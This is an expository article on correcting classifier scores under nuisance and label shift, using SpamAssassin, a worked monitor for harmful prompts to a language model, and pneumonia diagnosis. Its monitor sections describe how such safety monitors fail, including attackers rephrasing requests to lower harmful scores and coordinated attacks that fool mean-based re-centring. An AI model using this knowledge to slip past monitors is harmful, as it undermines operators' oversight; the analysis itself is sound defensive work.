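# Correcting a deployed classifier when only nuisance features shift

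## Signal features, nuisance features and a classifier's score

A binary classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score reaches a threshold. The score is higher the more evidence the input gives for the positive class, which is the class the operator wants to catch. A classifier that runs over a stream of inputs to catch something harmful serves as a monitor.

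Developers fit a classifier's score to examples from one time and place, and operators then use it in another, where the inputs differ. Some of the differences affect the evidence for the label, while others affect only features irrelevant to it, such as the year in a date or the brightness of a photograph. Changes in these irrelevant features still move the scores, because the classifier learned to give the features some weight. An operator can estimate part of that movement from a small unlabelled sample of new inputs (the reference sample) and remove it. Whether this correction is enough for a monitor whose missed detections have serious consequences depends on how the shift changes the scores.

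### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, is a convenient example because its score is just a sum. The filter tests each email against a list of rules (one checks for three exclamation marks in the subject line), adds up the points of the rules that match, and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*.

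The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of spam that it flags. One of the filter's developers reported test results in *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (jmason.ie, 2008). The default threshold gave a false-positive rate of 0.06% and a true-positive rate of 98.51%, so 1.49% of spam got through. At a threshold of 3.0, the filter missed only 0.26% of spam but flagged 0.43% of legitimate mail. Each such pair of rates is an operating point. The developers deliberately chose one with very few false alarms because they consider losing an email much worse than letting spam into the inbox, whereas someone screening for tumours would choose a different one.

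The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random spam email scores above a random legitimate one. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the threshold chosen, so a badly placed threshold does not lower it.

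Some classifiers also convert the score into a probability. Such a classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 80% are positive. AUROC cannot detect miscalibration either, because it evaluates only the ordering of the scores, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. Suppose a spam filter's score is the log-odds of spam, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of spam. Adding 3.5 to every score changes a probability of 3% to 51% but leaves AUROC unchanged.

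### What a shift changes and what it leaves fixed

Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) compactly defines covariate shift and label shift (under the name "prior probability shift"). Nuisance shift is a narrower notion.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | In a mail filter |
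|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs, p(x) | The label given the input, p(y given x) | Mail arrives in a new language |
| Label shift | The prevalence, that is, the share of positives, p(y) | The inputs within each class, p(x given y) | The same kinds of spam arrive in larger numbers |
| Nuisance shift | The nuisance features | The signal features, their relation to the label, and the prevalence | The year in the date header changes |

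The correct label depends on signal features but not on nuisance features, which a trained classifier may use anyway. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The cartoons keep the animal's label but change its ears and muzzle as well as its texture, so signal features shift too and this is more than a nuisance shift. In the finer taxonomy of *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a nuisance shift is a case of "global pure covariate shift", where the inputs change but the prevalence and the distribution of labels given the input stay the same. Classifying it this way assumes that the signal features determine the label, or at least that the nuisance features add no information about it once the signal features are known.

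Label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, so the true and false positive rates and AUROC that a monitor tracks stay the same. The share of flagged emails that are really spam changes, and so does the calibration. Under a nuisance shift, the scores within each class change, which also changes the rates. The average score over all mail can rise in either case. Apache SpamAssassin's *stats-set1*, a file of test statistics in version 4.0.2 of the filter, lists an average of 10.8 points for spam and −0.1 for other mail. At those averages, increasing spam's share of mail by ten percentage points would raise the overall average by about 1.1 points without any change in how the filter treats either class.

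Which features count as nuisances depends on the task. *Visual Representations* (2014) notes that a transformation can be a nuisance for one task and informative for another. Similarly, the Apache SpamAssassin project advises medical organisations to lower the points of drug-related rules, because a drug's name is decent evidence of spam in most inboxes but hardly any in a hospital's. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a nuisance for a task as a random variable that affects the data and is statistically independent of the label. This is stricter than the definition above, which allows a nuisance feature to correlate with the label by accident.

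### The offset identity

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) models this setting formally. Each input is a vector whose coordinates fall into two disjoint sets, signal coordinates S and nuisance coordinates N. Some linear rule using only the signal coordinates classifies every input correctly. The shift adds a random vector d to each input, and d is zero on every signal coordinate with probability 1.

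Take a trained classifier with a linear score, s(x) = w · x + b, and split its weights into w_S and w_N. Then

s(x + d) = w · x + b + w · d = s(x) + w_S · d_S + w_N · d_N.

Since d_S is zero, the middle term vanishes, which leaves

**s(x + d) = s(x) + w_N · d,**

where the product runs over the nuisance coordinates only. The average of w_N · d over inputs of the same class is the offset. Nothing about the signal features enters it.

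If d is the same for every input, the shift adds the same amount, c = w_N · d, to every score. The ranking of emails doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. But applying a threshold t to the new scores is equivalent to applying t − c to the old ones, so the operating point moves along the same ROC curve. Re-centring restores the original operating point by subtracting c from every score or raising the threshold by c. In a threshold re-set, the operator instead restores it by using the scores of benign inputs to choose a new threshold that flags a target share of them.

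Something close to this happened to SpamAssassin on 1 January 2010. One of its rules, meant to catch dates "grossly in the future", matched any year from 2010 to 2099, so practically all mail matched once 2010 began (Apache SpamAssassin, *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*, 2010). O'Shea's *NOTICE* (2010) put the addition at up to 3.6 points. jmason.ie's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010) gives 3.5, which lowered the effective threshold from 5.0 to 1.5 and produced a false-positive rate of 2% over the first 13 hours, compared with 0.06% in earlier tests. The offset was not perfectly constant, because spam with a forged future date had already received the points. Raising the threshold to 8.5 would therefore have restored the old treatment of ordinary mail but let some of that spam through.

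A downward offset is harder to notice than an upward one, which leads users to complain about lost mail. If every score drops by 2 points, a filter with its threshold at 3.0 behaves as it originally did at 5.0. By the 2008 figures, its false positives fall from 0.43% to 0.06%, which looks like an improvement, but missed spam rises from 0.26% to 1.49%, nearly six times as much.

If d varies from input to input, the identity still holds for each input, but the amount added to the score also varies. Suppose that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and that the class averages are 2 apart. AUROC is then 0.92. Now let w_N · d vary independently of the input, also with standard deviation 1. The standard deviation within each class grows to √2, the averages stay 2 apart, and AUROC falls to 0.84. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate drops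 from 37% to 18%, even with the threshold chosen perfectly for the new conditions. Subtracting an average cannot recover this part of the loss. If w_N · d varies enough, the result is ranking failure, where positive inputs no longer score reliably above negative ones and no threshold works well.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that detect cars in laser scans. A threshold carried over to new conditions can fail because of "shifted values", which a threshold selected in those conditions compensates for, or because of "weaker separation", which makes every threshold perform worse. A real shift can cause both. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a fake-news classifier was applied to topics absent from its training data. Its average precision, which measures ranking without a threshold, fell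 from 0.9995 to 0.9475, a real but moderate loss, and AUROC stayed high. The decision rule at the old threshold became unusable, partly because fake news was also rarer in the new data.

### Why trained classifiers use nuisance features

All of this depends on w_N being nonzero. If the nuisance features were independent of the label and the training data were clean and unlimited, training would tend to push their weights to zero. Finite samples prevent this because unrelated features correlate with the label by chance. With 300 training examples, the measured correlation between the label and an unrelated feature has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the largest correlation among 299 such features is typically near 0.18. A fitting procedure cannot distinguish that correlation from a weak real signal.

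Wrong training labels make a classifier rely more on nuisance features. The signal features indicate the correct label, so a model that fits a mislabelled example exactly has to use the nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the training labels flipped. As the training set grew, the classifier gave weight to more nuisance features, and the average weight increased. Its accuracy rose under the training conditions but fell under a nuisance shift. With clean labels, more data improved accuracy under both conditions. Their explanation is that a larger data set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

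A nuisance feature may also truly predict the label in the training data, for reasons that later stop holding. The date rule is probably an example. Before 2010, any message dated 2010 had a false date, and the automatic procedure that sets the points is unlikely to have given the rule 3.5 points unless false dates were more common in spam than in legitimate mail.

How much damage these weights can do is the subject of Sanyal and colleagues' main theorem. Let m be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. The theorem requires that

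- each of the m weights has a size between a floor τ and a ceiling M;
- the average shift runs against the weights, lowering the score by at least γ per unit of total nuisance weight;
- no input has a positive score so high that the shift could not plausibly cancel it (the largest, C, is at most mτγ);
- the components of the shift vary independently, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

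An input that the classifier had placed in the positive class then falls to the wrong side of zero with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = (mτγ − C)² / (2mσ²M²).

Suppose a classifier has 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.1, and its largest score is 1. If each feature shifts in the harmful direction by 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then Γ is 4.5. Although no single weight looks alarming, at least 98.9% of the positive inputs become missed detections.

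The result depends heavily on the direction of the shift. In the simulation, the researchers built the shift from the classifier's own weights, moving each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. When they turned the shift away from this worst-case direction, better accuracy under the training conditions went with worse accuracy under the shift only up to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the effect faded towards 90. Nothing in particular makes a natural shift oppose every weight, and its parts will often cancel out. Sanyal and colleagues reasonably reply that an exact right angle is very unlikely and that a slight deviation from one is enough.

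The theorem can also be read as support for re-centring, though the paper does not pursue this reading. In the example, the added amount averages −2.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The average grows in proportion to m and the standard deviation only with the square root of m, so a shift that pushes many small weights the same way acts almost like a constant. Re-centring is therefore rather well suited to the case where the old threshold fails worst.

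Sanyal and colleagues also trained neural networks on images. Models that do better under the training conditions usually do better under shifted ones too, a regularity known as "accuracy on the line". In the first experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly correlated with the label (whether the digit was below 5), and flipped some of the labels. They trained networks until they made no errors on the training set, then tested them on data where colour and label matched much less often. The regularity held when few labels were flipped but reversed when many were. The second experiment used about 400 models on satellite images, with a label-noise probability of 0.5 and a region of the world that matched the type of object in 90% of the training images. The reversal appeared again in models that fitted the noisy labels completely, but not in models trained on clean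 labels or those that stopped short of a complete fit.

These results are good evidence that fitting label noise makes networks rely on nuisance features. They are weaker evidence about offsets, because colour and region were tied to the label in training. The digit test changed that tie, which pushes the two classes in different directions. The noise in the satellite labels was also heavy. However, the absence of a reversal in pooled results is not much reassurance. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that accuracy on the line can come from pooling dissimilar test examples, which hides subsets where spurious correlations do harm.

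### Where the linear picture is an approximation

The identity is exact for a linear score. For a neural network it holds to first order. A small shift d in the nuisance features changes the score by roughly d times the score's slope along those features, and this slope differs from input to input. The same change in brightness can therefore add a lot to some scores and nothing to others. Converting scores to probabilities also makes a constant shift uneven, even when the score is linear. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73% but one of 99% only to 99.6%, so an operator has to subtract the offset before the conversion.

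Placing signal and nuisance features in disjoint coordinates is also an idealisation. Changing an image's brightness alters every pixel, including those that form the outline of a digit. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not separate in the raw data, but expect them to do so in a latent space, the internal representation that a network computes, where a few components suffice for the task. This matters for probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The algebra holds exactly for a linear probe on those activations, but only measurement can show whether a given change leaves the signal directions unaltered.

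## A text monitor worked through with numbers

We can compute exactly how much a correction recovers in a constructed example, because every error rate follows from the set-up. Consider a monitor that reads the prompts users send to a language model and flags those that ask for help with something harmful. Its scores for benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for harmful prompts follow N(3,1), and 1% of prompts are harmful. The operator sets the threshold at 2.326 so that the monitor flags 1% of benign prompts. At that threshold, it flags 75% of harmful prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, the monitor therefore flags 75 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.983.

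Prompt length doesn't affect whether a request is harmful, but the monitor gives it a weight of 0.4, so each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.4 to the score. This is easy to overlook because length accounts for only 0.16 of the benign scores' variance of 1. Suppose users start pasting in whole documents, and every prompt becomes 2 standard deviations longer. By the offset identity, every score rises by 0.8. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, and detection rises from 75% to 93%. The monitor now flags about 630 benign prompts in every 10,000.

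If prompts become shorter by the same amount, every score falls by 0.8. The false-positive rate drops to 0.09% and the detection rate to 45%, so 55 of the 100 harmful prompts get through instead of 25. As with the spam filter, this can look like an improvement, because reviewers receive 54 alerts instead of 174, and 84% of them are correct, up from 43%.

### Estimating the offset

The simplest estimate of the offset is the mean score of the reference sample minus the mean score under the old conditions:

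ĉ = (new mean score) − (old mean score).

The old mean is 0.03, because 1% of prompts average 3 and the rest average 0. With the longer prompts, the new mean is 0.83, which gives ĉ = 0.8. Raising the threshold by this amount, to 3.126, returns the monitor to 1% false positives and 75% detection without any labelling.

The mean of a real reference sample is noisy. Over benign and harmful prompts together, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.04, so the mean of n prompts has a standard error of 1.04/√n, or about 0.1 for 100 prompts. (This treats the old mean as exact. If it also comes from only 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15.) An estimate that is 0.1 too high gives a false-positive rate of 0.76%, and one that is 0.1 too low gives 1.30%, with detection between 72% and 78%. About two samples in three fall within these limits. An error of 0.2 in either direction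 gives a false-positive rate of about 0.6% or 1.7%, still much closer to the target than the uncorrected 6.4% or 0.09%. Getting the rate to within a tenth of its target in about two samples out of three takes nearly 800 prompts.

A sample this small is enough because the correction estimates a single number, no matter how many features the monitor uses. Repairing the features themselves is much harder. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses how to remove a mean shift from a whole representation of d dimensions when the direction of the shift is unknown. The evidence needed to detect such a shift grows with √d, but the evidence needed to remove it grows with d, so a test can detect some shifts almost every time even though no linear edit of the representation can repair them.

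An operator who suspects length can estimate the offset more precisely by measuring length directly. If prompts are 2 standard deviations longer on average, and the weight on length is 0.4, the predicted offset is 0.8. This prediction uses no scores, and its standard error over 100 prompts is only 0.04. Comparing it with ĉ also helps check whether length explains the shift. If the mean score rises by 0.8 but length does not change, the rise needs another explanation. However, this check covers only the nuisance features that somebody has thought of.

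### Re-setting the threshold on benign prompts

Re-setting the threshold on benign prompts from the new conditions works however the shift changed the shape of the benign score distribution, because it doesn't assume a constant offset. But it needs more data, because the threshold depends on the top 1% of that distribution, where a small sample has almost no points.

A short derivation gives the minimum. Let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it by bad luck. The most cautious threshold that n benign scores can supply is the largest of them. This threshold is too low only if all n scores lie below the true cut-off for α. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent prompts the probability that all of them do is (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

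n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

For a 1% rate with 95% confidence, n must be at least 299 prompts. A 5% rate needs 59, and a 0.1% rate needs 2,995. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the largest score fails the test, every lower one fails too. With a smaller sample, therefore, no threshold chosen from the sorted scores would pass.

The general rule comes from Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics*. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n benign scores, the probability that its false-positive rate exceeds α is at most

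v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

and the rule takes the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. Setting k = n leaves only the term (1 − α)ⁿ, which is the case above. The benign prompts must be separate from those used to train the monitor, but the rule requires nothing of the scores' distribution.

Meeting the guarantee lowers detection. The largest of 299 benign scores is typically about 2.83, and at that threshold the false-positive rate is 0.23% and the monitor catches only 57% of harmful prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts, the rule allows the threshold to be the fifth-largest score, typically about 2.60, which raises detection to 66%. Re-centring can give the same 95% confidence with 100 unlabelled prompts, but only if the offset is constant. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the re-centred threshold as a safety margin then gives detection of about 69%.

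Other finite-sample bounds can be much looser when false positives are rare. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives an upper bound on the false-positive rate equal to the empirical rate plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 299 prompts and δ = 0.05, the added term is 7.9 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes more than 18,000 prompts. The bound is loose because it relies on an inequality that covers every possible threshold at once. As the paper also notes, controlling false positives does not by itself bound the rate of missed unsafe inputs. The same limitation applies to Tong and colleagues' rule.

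Benign prompts also need to be labeled as such, but these labels are easy to get if the operator has a trusted source of ordinary prompts. Random traffic is a poor substitute, even when only 1% of it is harmful. A sample of 299 random prompts contains about three harmful ones, and one of these will usually have the highest score. The resulting threshold is typically about 3.8, and detection falls to 22%.

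The rule also requires the benign examples to be independent, which is easy to miss. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied the rule to monitors for language-model agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. One data set supplied only 23 independent benign units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-positive rate, so the procedure set no threshold. Gao also stresses that the operator should count whatever unit triggers a review. If the text monitor checks ten messages in each conversation and flags 1% of benign messages, it flags up to 10% of benign conversations. To hold the rate at 1% per conversation, the operator needs the highest score from each of 299 benign conversations, and 299 messages from thirty conversations are not enough.

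Finally, the reference prompts have to resemble the prompts the monitor will receive. In another of Gao's data sets, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. Shire and Kim (2026) apply the same reasoning in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* to monitors that read a language model's internal activations. Benign scores collected before a model update may not satisfy the rule's assumptions, but benign scores collected after it could, if the prompts come from the deployment population.

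### When the shift is not a constant offset

The table compares the two corrections in the original case and in three cases where the shift is not a constant offset. Each cell gives the false-positive rate and then the detection rate, ignoring sampling error.

| Change | Change in mean score | Old threshold | After re-centring | After a threshold re-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts 2 standard deviations longer | +0.80 | 6.4%, 93% | 1%, 75% | 1%, 75% |
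| All prompts 2 standard deviations shorter | −0.80 | 0.09%, 45% | 1%, 75% | 1%, 75% |
| Prevalence rises from 1% to 25% | +0.72 | 1%, 75% | 0.12%, 48% | 1%, 75% |
| Standard deviation in each class grows to 1.3 | 0 | 3.7%, 70% | 3.7%, 70% | 1%, 49% |
| Mean harmful score falls from 3 to 1.5 | −0.015 | 1%, 20% | 1%, 21% | 1%, 20% |

When harmful prompts become more common, for example in a coordinated attack, the mean score rises and the estimator counts the rise as an offset. At a prevalence of 25%, re-centring raises the threshold by 0.72, which makes a monitor that was working properly more lenient just as attacks increase. Of the 2,500 harmful prompts in 10,000, about 1,300 then get through instead of 625.

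Smaller increases in the share of harmful prompts reduce detection less. Each additional percentage point adds 0.03 to the mean, so a rise to 5% lowers detection by only about 4 percentage points. Using the median instead of the mean helps somewhat in the extreme case. The median rises by 0.41 rather than 0.72, and detection falls to 60% rather than 48%.

Knowing the new prevalence would remove the confusion. At prevalence π, the expected mean without an offset is 3π, so the offset is the new mean minus 3π, which for π = 25% is correctly zero. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) develops this idea for classifiers that output probabilities. Its method works for any kind of shift and adjusts all predictions until the average prediction for each class equals the known share of that class. The adjustment has to suit the loss being measured, because the wrong one can increase that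 loss. Adjusting by adding a constant to every probability is guaranteed to reduce the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), while multiplying the class probabilities by constant weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 is guaranteed to reduce log-loss.

For the text monitor's two normal distributions, the log-odds that a prompt with score s is harmful are 3s − 9.1, so an offset of 0.8 in the score adds 2.4 to the log-odds. This raises the average predicted probability from 1% to about 3.5%. Additive adjustment subtracts 2.5 percentage points from every prediction and leaves most benign prompts with a negative probability, which Heiser and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. Multiplicative adjustment multiplies the odds by a constant, which subtracts a constant from the log-odds. With two classes, this is re-centring, except that the constant comes from the known prevalence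 instead of the old mean score. Here the adjustment subtracts 2.4 from the log-odds, which removes the offset exactly.

The guarantee requires the exact class distribution of the inputs, though Heiser and colleagues report that an approximate one often reduces the loss in practice. A hospital may have these figures, but the operator of a monitor for harmful prompts usually doesn't, because the prevalence depends on what attackers decide to do. (If only the prevalence has changed, the standard prior-probability correction described in the section on medical diagnosis applies.) The guarantee also concerns the average loss over all inputs, so when 99% of inputs are benign, that average can improve while detection stays poor.

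**Spread.** Length can also become more variable without changing on average, for example when some users paste in documents while others send a few words. If the spread of lengths grows by a factor of about 2.3, the standard deviation of the scores within each class rises from 1 to 1.3. The false-positive rate rises to 3.7%, and re-centring can't correct it because the mean hasn't moved. Resetting the threshold or dividing the scores by 1.3 restores the 1% rate but reduces detection to 49%.

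No correction of this type can avoid that loss. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026), a paper on detectors of synthetic speech, proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the available pairs of error rates unchanged, even if the operator estimates the transformation from unlabelled data. Re-centring and rescaling are both such transformations, so they only select a point on the new ROC curve, which is worse in this example, with an AUROC of 0.95. A correction that uses only the score cannot distinguish a harmful short prompt from a benign long one with the same score.

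**Weaker harmful scores.** The last row of the table is the most worrying for a monitor. Suppose attackers learn to phrase requests so that the signal features are less obvious, and the mean harmful score falls from 3 to 1.5. The monitor then detects 20% of harmful prompts instead of 75%. Benign scores haven't changed, so the false-positive rate is still 1% and resetting the threshold changes nothing. The overall mean moves by only 0.015, because only one prompt in a hundred is harmful. An operator would need about 19,000 unlabelled prompts to reduce the standard error to half that amount, and even then couldn't tell what caused such a small change.

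Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. To catch 75% of harmful prompts again, the operator would have to set it at 0.83, where the monitor flags 20% of benign prompts.

Varshney made a similar comparison on constructed scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026). According to Shire and Kim's summary, translating the scores left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the fixed threshold, and re-fitting the threshold recovered most of this loss. When Varshney attenuated the signal instead, re-fitting recovered less than half of the loss. The text monitor shows the same pattern more severely, because overall accuracy gives little weight to a rare harmful class.

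### Why unlabelled scores cannot settle the cause

A larger sample or a better statistic would not solve these problems. The prevalence case does look different from a constant offset in a plot of the scores, because a second hump appears around 3, but one can't tell from the plot what the hump consists of.

Suppose that 90% of the new scores follow N(0,1) and 10% follow N(3,1). An attack may have raised the prevalence of harmful prompts to 10%, in which case every prompt in the upper cluster is harmful. The old threshold still gives 1% false positives and 75% detection, so it needs no change. Alternatively, students in a computer-security course may have started using the service and pasting exploit code into innocent questions. In that case, nine-tenths of the upper cluster is benign and the prevalence is still 1%. The old threshold now flags 7.7% of benign prompts, and keeping false positives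 to 1% would require a threshold of about 4.23.

The distribution of scores is identical in both cases, so any procedure that uses only unlabelled scores must give the same threshold in both (or the same probabilities over thresholds, if it is randomised). More data only gives a more precise estimate of that shared distribution, which doesn't help tell the cases apart. If the cluster is an attack, moving the threshold to 4.23 cuts detection from 75% to 11%. Keeping the old threshold sends reviewers nearly eight times as many false alarms as planned if the cluster is the course.

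A correction settles whether the cluster is harmful by assumption. Prior-probability correction assumes that the features within each class are distributed as before, which implies that the cluster is harmful. If the operator instead assumes that the prevalence is still 1%, most of the cluster must be benign. Either assumption may be reasonable, but the operator has to justify it from what they know about the service.

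Resetting the threshold on known benign prompts uses labels, so it does distinguish the two cases, but it may not help the operator. If the cluster is the course, the threshold that restores 1% false positives also cuts detection to 11%. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports a similar result for scores that measure harmful intent inside language models. A threshold set from benign prompts alone worked well on paraphrased and English prompts, but when the benign prompts changed, detection on a set of jailbreaks fell to 3%, compared with 25% for the best threshold.

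*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the unavoidable error in repairing the confidence scores that a language model attaches to its answers. It measures a score by its squared error as a probability that the answer is correct. The repair method fits an increasing function of the old score to a correctness probe's predictions on unlabelled prompts from the new population. The bound applies when only those prompts and a fixed probe are available. Suppose two populations look identical without labels, but at a certain score the true rate of correct answers is q + √δ in one and q − √δ in the other. A repair has to output the same value, v, for both. Its squared error is (v − q − √δ)² in the first population and (v − q + √δ)² in the second. The larger of these is smallest when v = q, where both equal δ. So every repair that outputs a function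 of the score has a worst-case excess error of at least δ.

In the text monitor, a prompt with a score of 4 almost certainly belongs to the cluster. Its probability of being harmful is nearly 100% if the cluster is an attack and about 10% if the cluster is the course. The safest single estimate is about 55%, which is off by about 45 percentage points in either case, giving a squared error of about 0.20. That estimate is almost useless to an operator deciding whether to block such prompts.

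Dey and colleagues also distinguished errors that average out from errors that don't, by comparing three probes with the same overall mean squared error on 2,000 unlabelled prompts. When a probe's errors cancelled out among answers with the same score, the repair was almost perfect, with an excess error of at most 0.00003. When the probe was 0.08 too high everywhere, the excess error was 0.0064, which is 0.08 squared, and more prompts did not reduce it. The offset in the text monitor causes the same problem, because a constant error in whatever serves as the reference passes straight into the correction.

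Correction without labels can still help in practice. When Dey and colleagues adapted the scores of two small language models to new difficulty levels, tasks and subjects, their method reduced squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a correction fitted to the old labels. The bound describes a worst case, and the real shifts evidently left the probe's average errors small enough for the correction to be useful. But lower squared error did not always improve decisions based on the scores. In one test, a rule accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. The method lowered one model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

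Other work is consistent with the bound. According to Shire and Kim, an anonymous submission, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), proves that no function computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every possible update of a model. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models used as judges, constructs a test case that keeps the distribution of scores fixed while reversing the relation between score and label. Reweighting the old data to match the new scores cannot help there, as the scores already match. The reversal is artificial, but such a correction could not detect it. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) tests whether unlabelled predictions can reveal which tumour subtypes are missing from a group of patients. The strongest detector had an F1 score (which combines precision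 and recall) of 0.995 when nothing else had changed, but only 0.543 when the inputs shifted strongly and the mix of subtypes also changed.

A few labels can help the operator tell whether the cluster comes from the course or an attack, which unlabelled scores cannot do, however many there are. Of ten prompts read from the upper part of the cluster, about one will be harmful if it comes from the course, and practically all will be if it comes from an attack. Two experiments found that samples of about this size were enough to place a threshold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. Where the share of positive cases had changed, re-fitting the probe's threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap, although even the best threshold there was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate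 than always answering "not ready". *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a study of detectors for AI alignment failures, found that ten labelled items recovered most of the loss from a badly placed threshold, while a standard label-free correction for prevalence did not help.

Only 1% of the text monitor's prompts are harmful, whereas positive cases made up 13% to 29% of the video experiment's data where the share had changed. To find ten harmful prompts by random sampling, the operator has to label about 1,000. The monitor should catch seven or eight of those ten if it is working normally, and about two if harmful scores have fallen to a mean of 1.5. Sampling just below the threshold helps only a little, because with that lower mean, only about 3% of prompts scoring between 1 and 2.326 are harmful.

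Labelling only the alerts takes less work, and most operators do it, but it cannot replace that search because a weakened monitor and a drop in harmful prompts can produce nearly the same alerts. After the mean harmful score falls to 1.5, 10,000 prompts produce about 20 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and the monitor misses 80 of the 100 harmful prompts. If the monitor still works but only 27 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful, they produce about 20 correct alerts and 100 false ones, and the monitor misses 7 harmful prompts.

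## Medical diagnosis when the disease becomes more common

Re-centring removes a rise in the scores as if it were an error. In medicine, the same rise may mean that more people are ill, in which case each patient's probability of disease should go up. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a clinic that trains a classifier in August to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays, using the previous year's X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. For several months the classifier predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, but in January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of the past week's patients. The classifier hasn't changed, so the patients or their X-rays must have. The clinic wants to know how common pneumonia now is and whether it can still trust the predictions.

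### The label-shift assumption

The clinic can answer these questions only if it assumes that something stayed the same. Label shift, in which only the prevalence changes, is often a reasonable assumption in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Pneumonia should look much the same on an X-ray in January as in August. But the probability of disease given the symptoms does change. A patient with a cough may be unlikely to have pneumonia in an ordinary month but much more likely to have it during an epidemic. Under covariate shift, by contrast, that probability stays fixed, so a classifier that estimates it correctly needs no correction.

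If the clinic knows the new prevalence π′ as well as the old one π, Bayes' rule gives the prior-probability correction:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

The correction adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. If the prevalence rises from 0.1% to 4.7%, the constant is 3.9, and a predicted probability of 2% becomes 50%. Like re-centring, the correction is equivalent to moving the threshold when there are two classes. The difficulty is finding the new prevalence, π′, without any new diagnoses.

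### Estimating the new prevalence

The simplest estimate needs only the share of patients that the classifier flags. Suppose it flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity, or true-positive rate) and 5% of healthy ones. At the old prevalence of 0.1%, it flags 5.1% of all patients. This week it flags 9%. Under label shift the two rates still hold, so the new prevalence q satisfies

0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.09,

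which gives q = (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 4.7%.

Lipton and colleagues generalise this to any number of classes and call it black box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. On held-out labelled data, the operator measures how often each prediction occurs together with each true class (the confusion matrix). The operator then counts how often the classifier predicts each class on new, unlabelled data and solves the resulting linear equations by inverting the matrix. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of the method in 1966.

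The share of patients that a classifier flags can be higher or lower than the true prevalence. Lipton and colleagues suspect that more than 5% of their January patients have pneumonia, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases. They are right if the classifier raises few false alarms. For example, a classifier that flags 60% of ill patients and 0.04% of healthy ones would flag 0.1% of patients in August, and if it flagged 5% in January, the prevalence would be 8.3%. In the example with 9% flagged, about half of the flags are false, so the prevalence is lower than the flagged share.

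The estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true prevalence as the samples grow, under three conditions:

- label shift holds;
- every class in the new data also occurs in the training data;
- the confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that the sensitivity differs from the false-positive rate.

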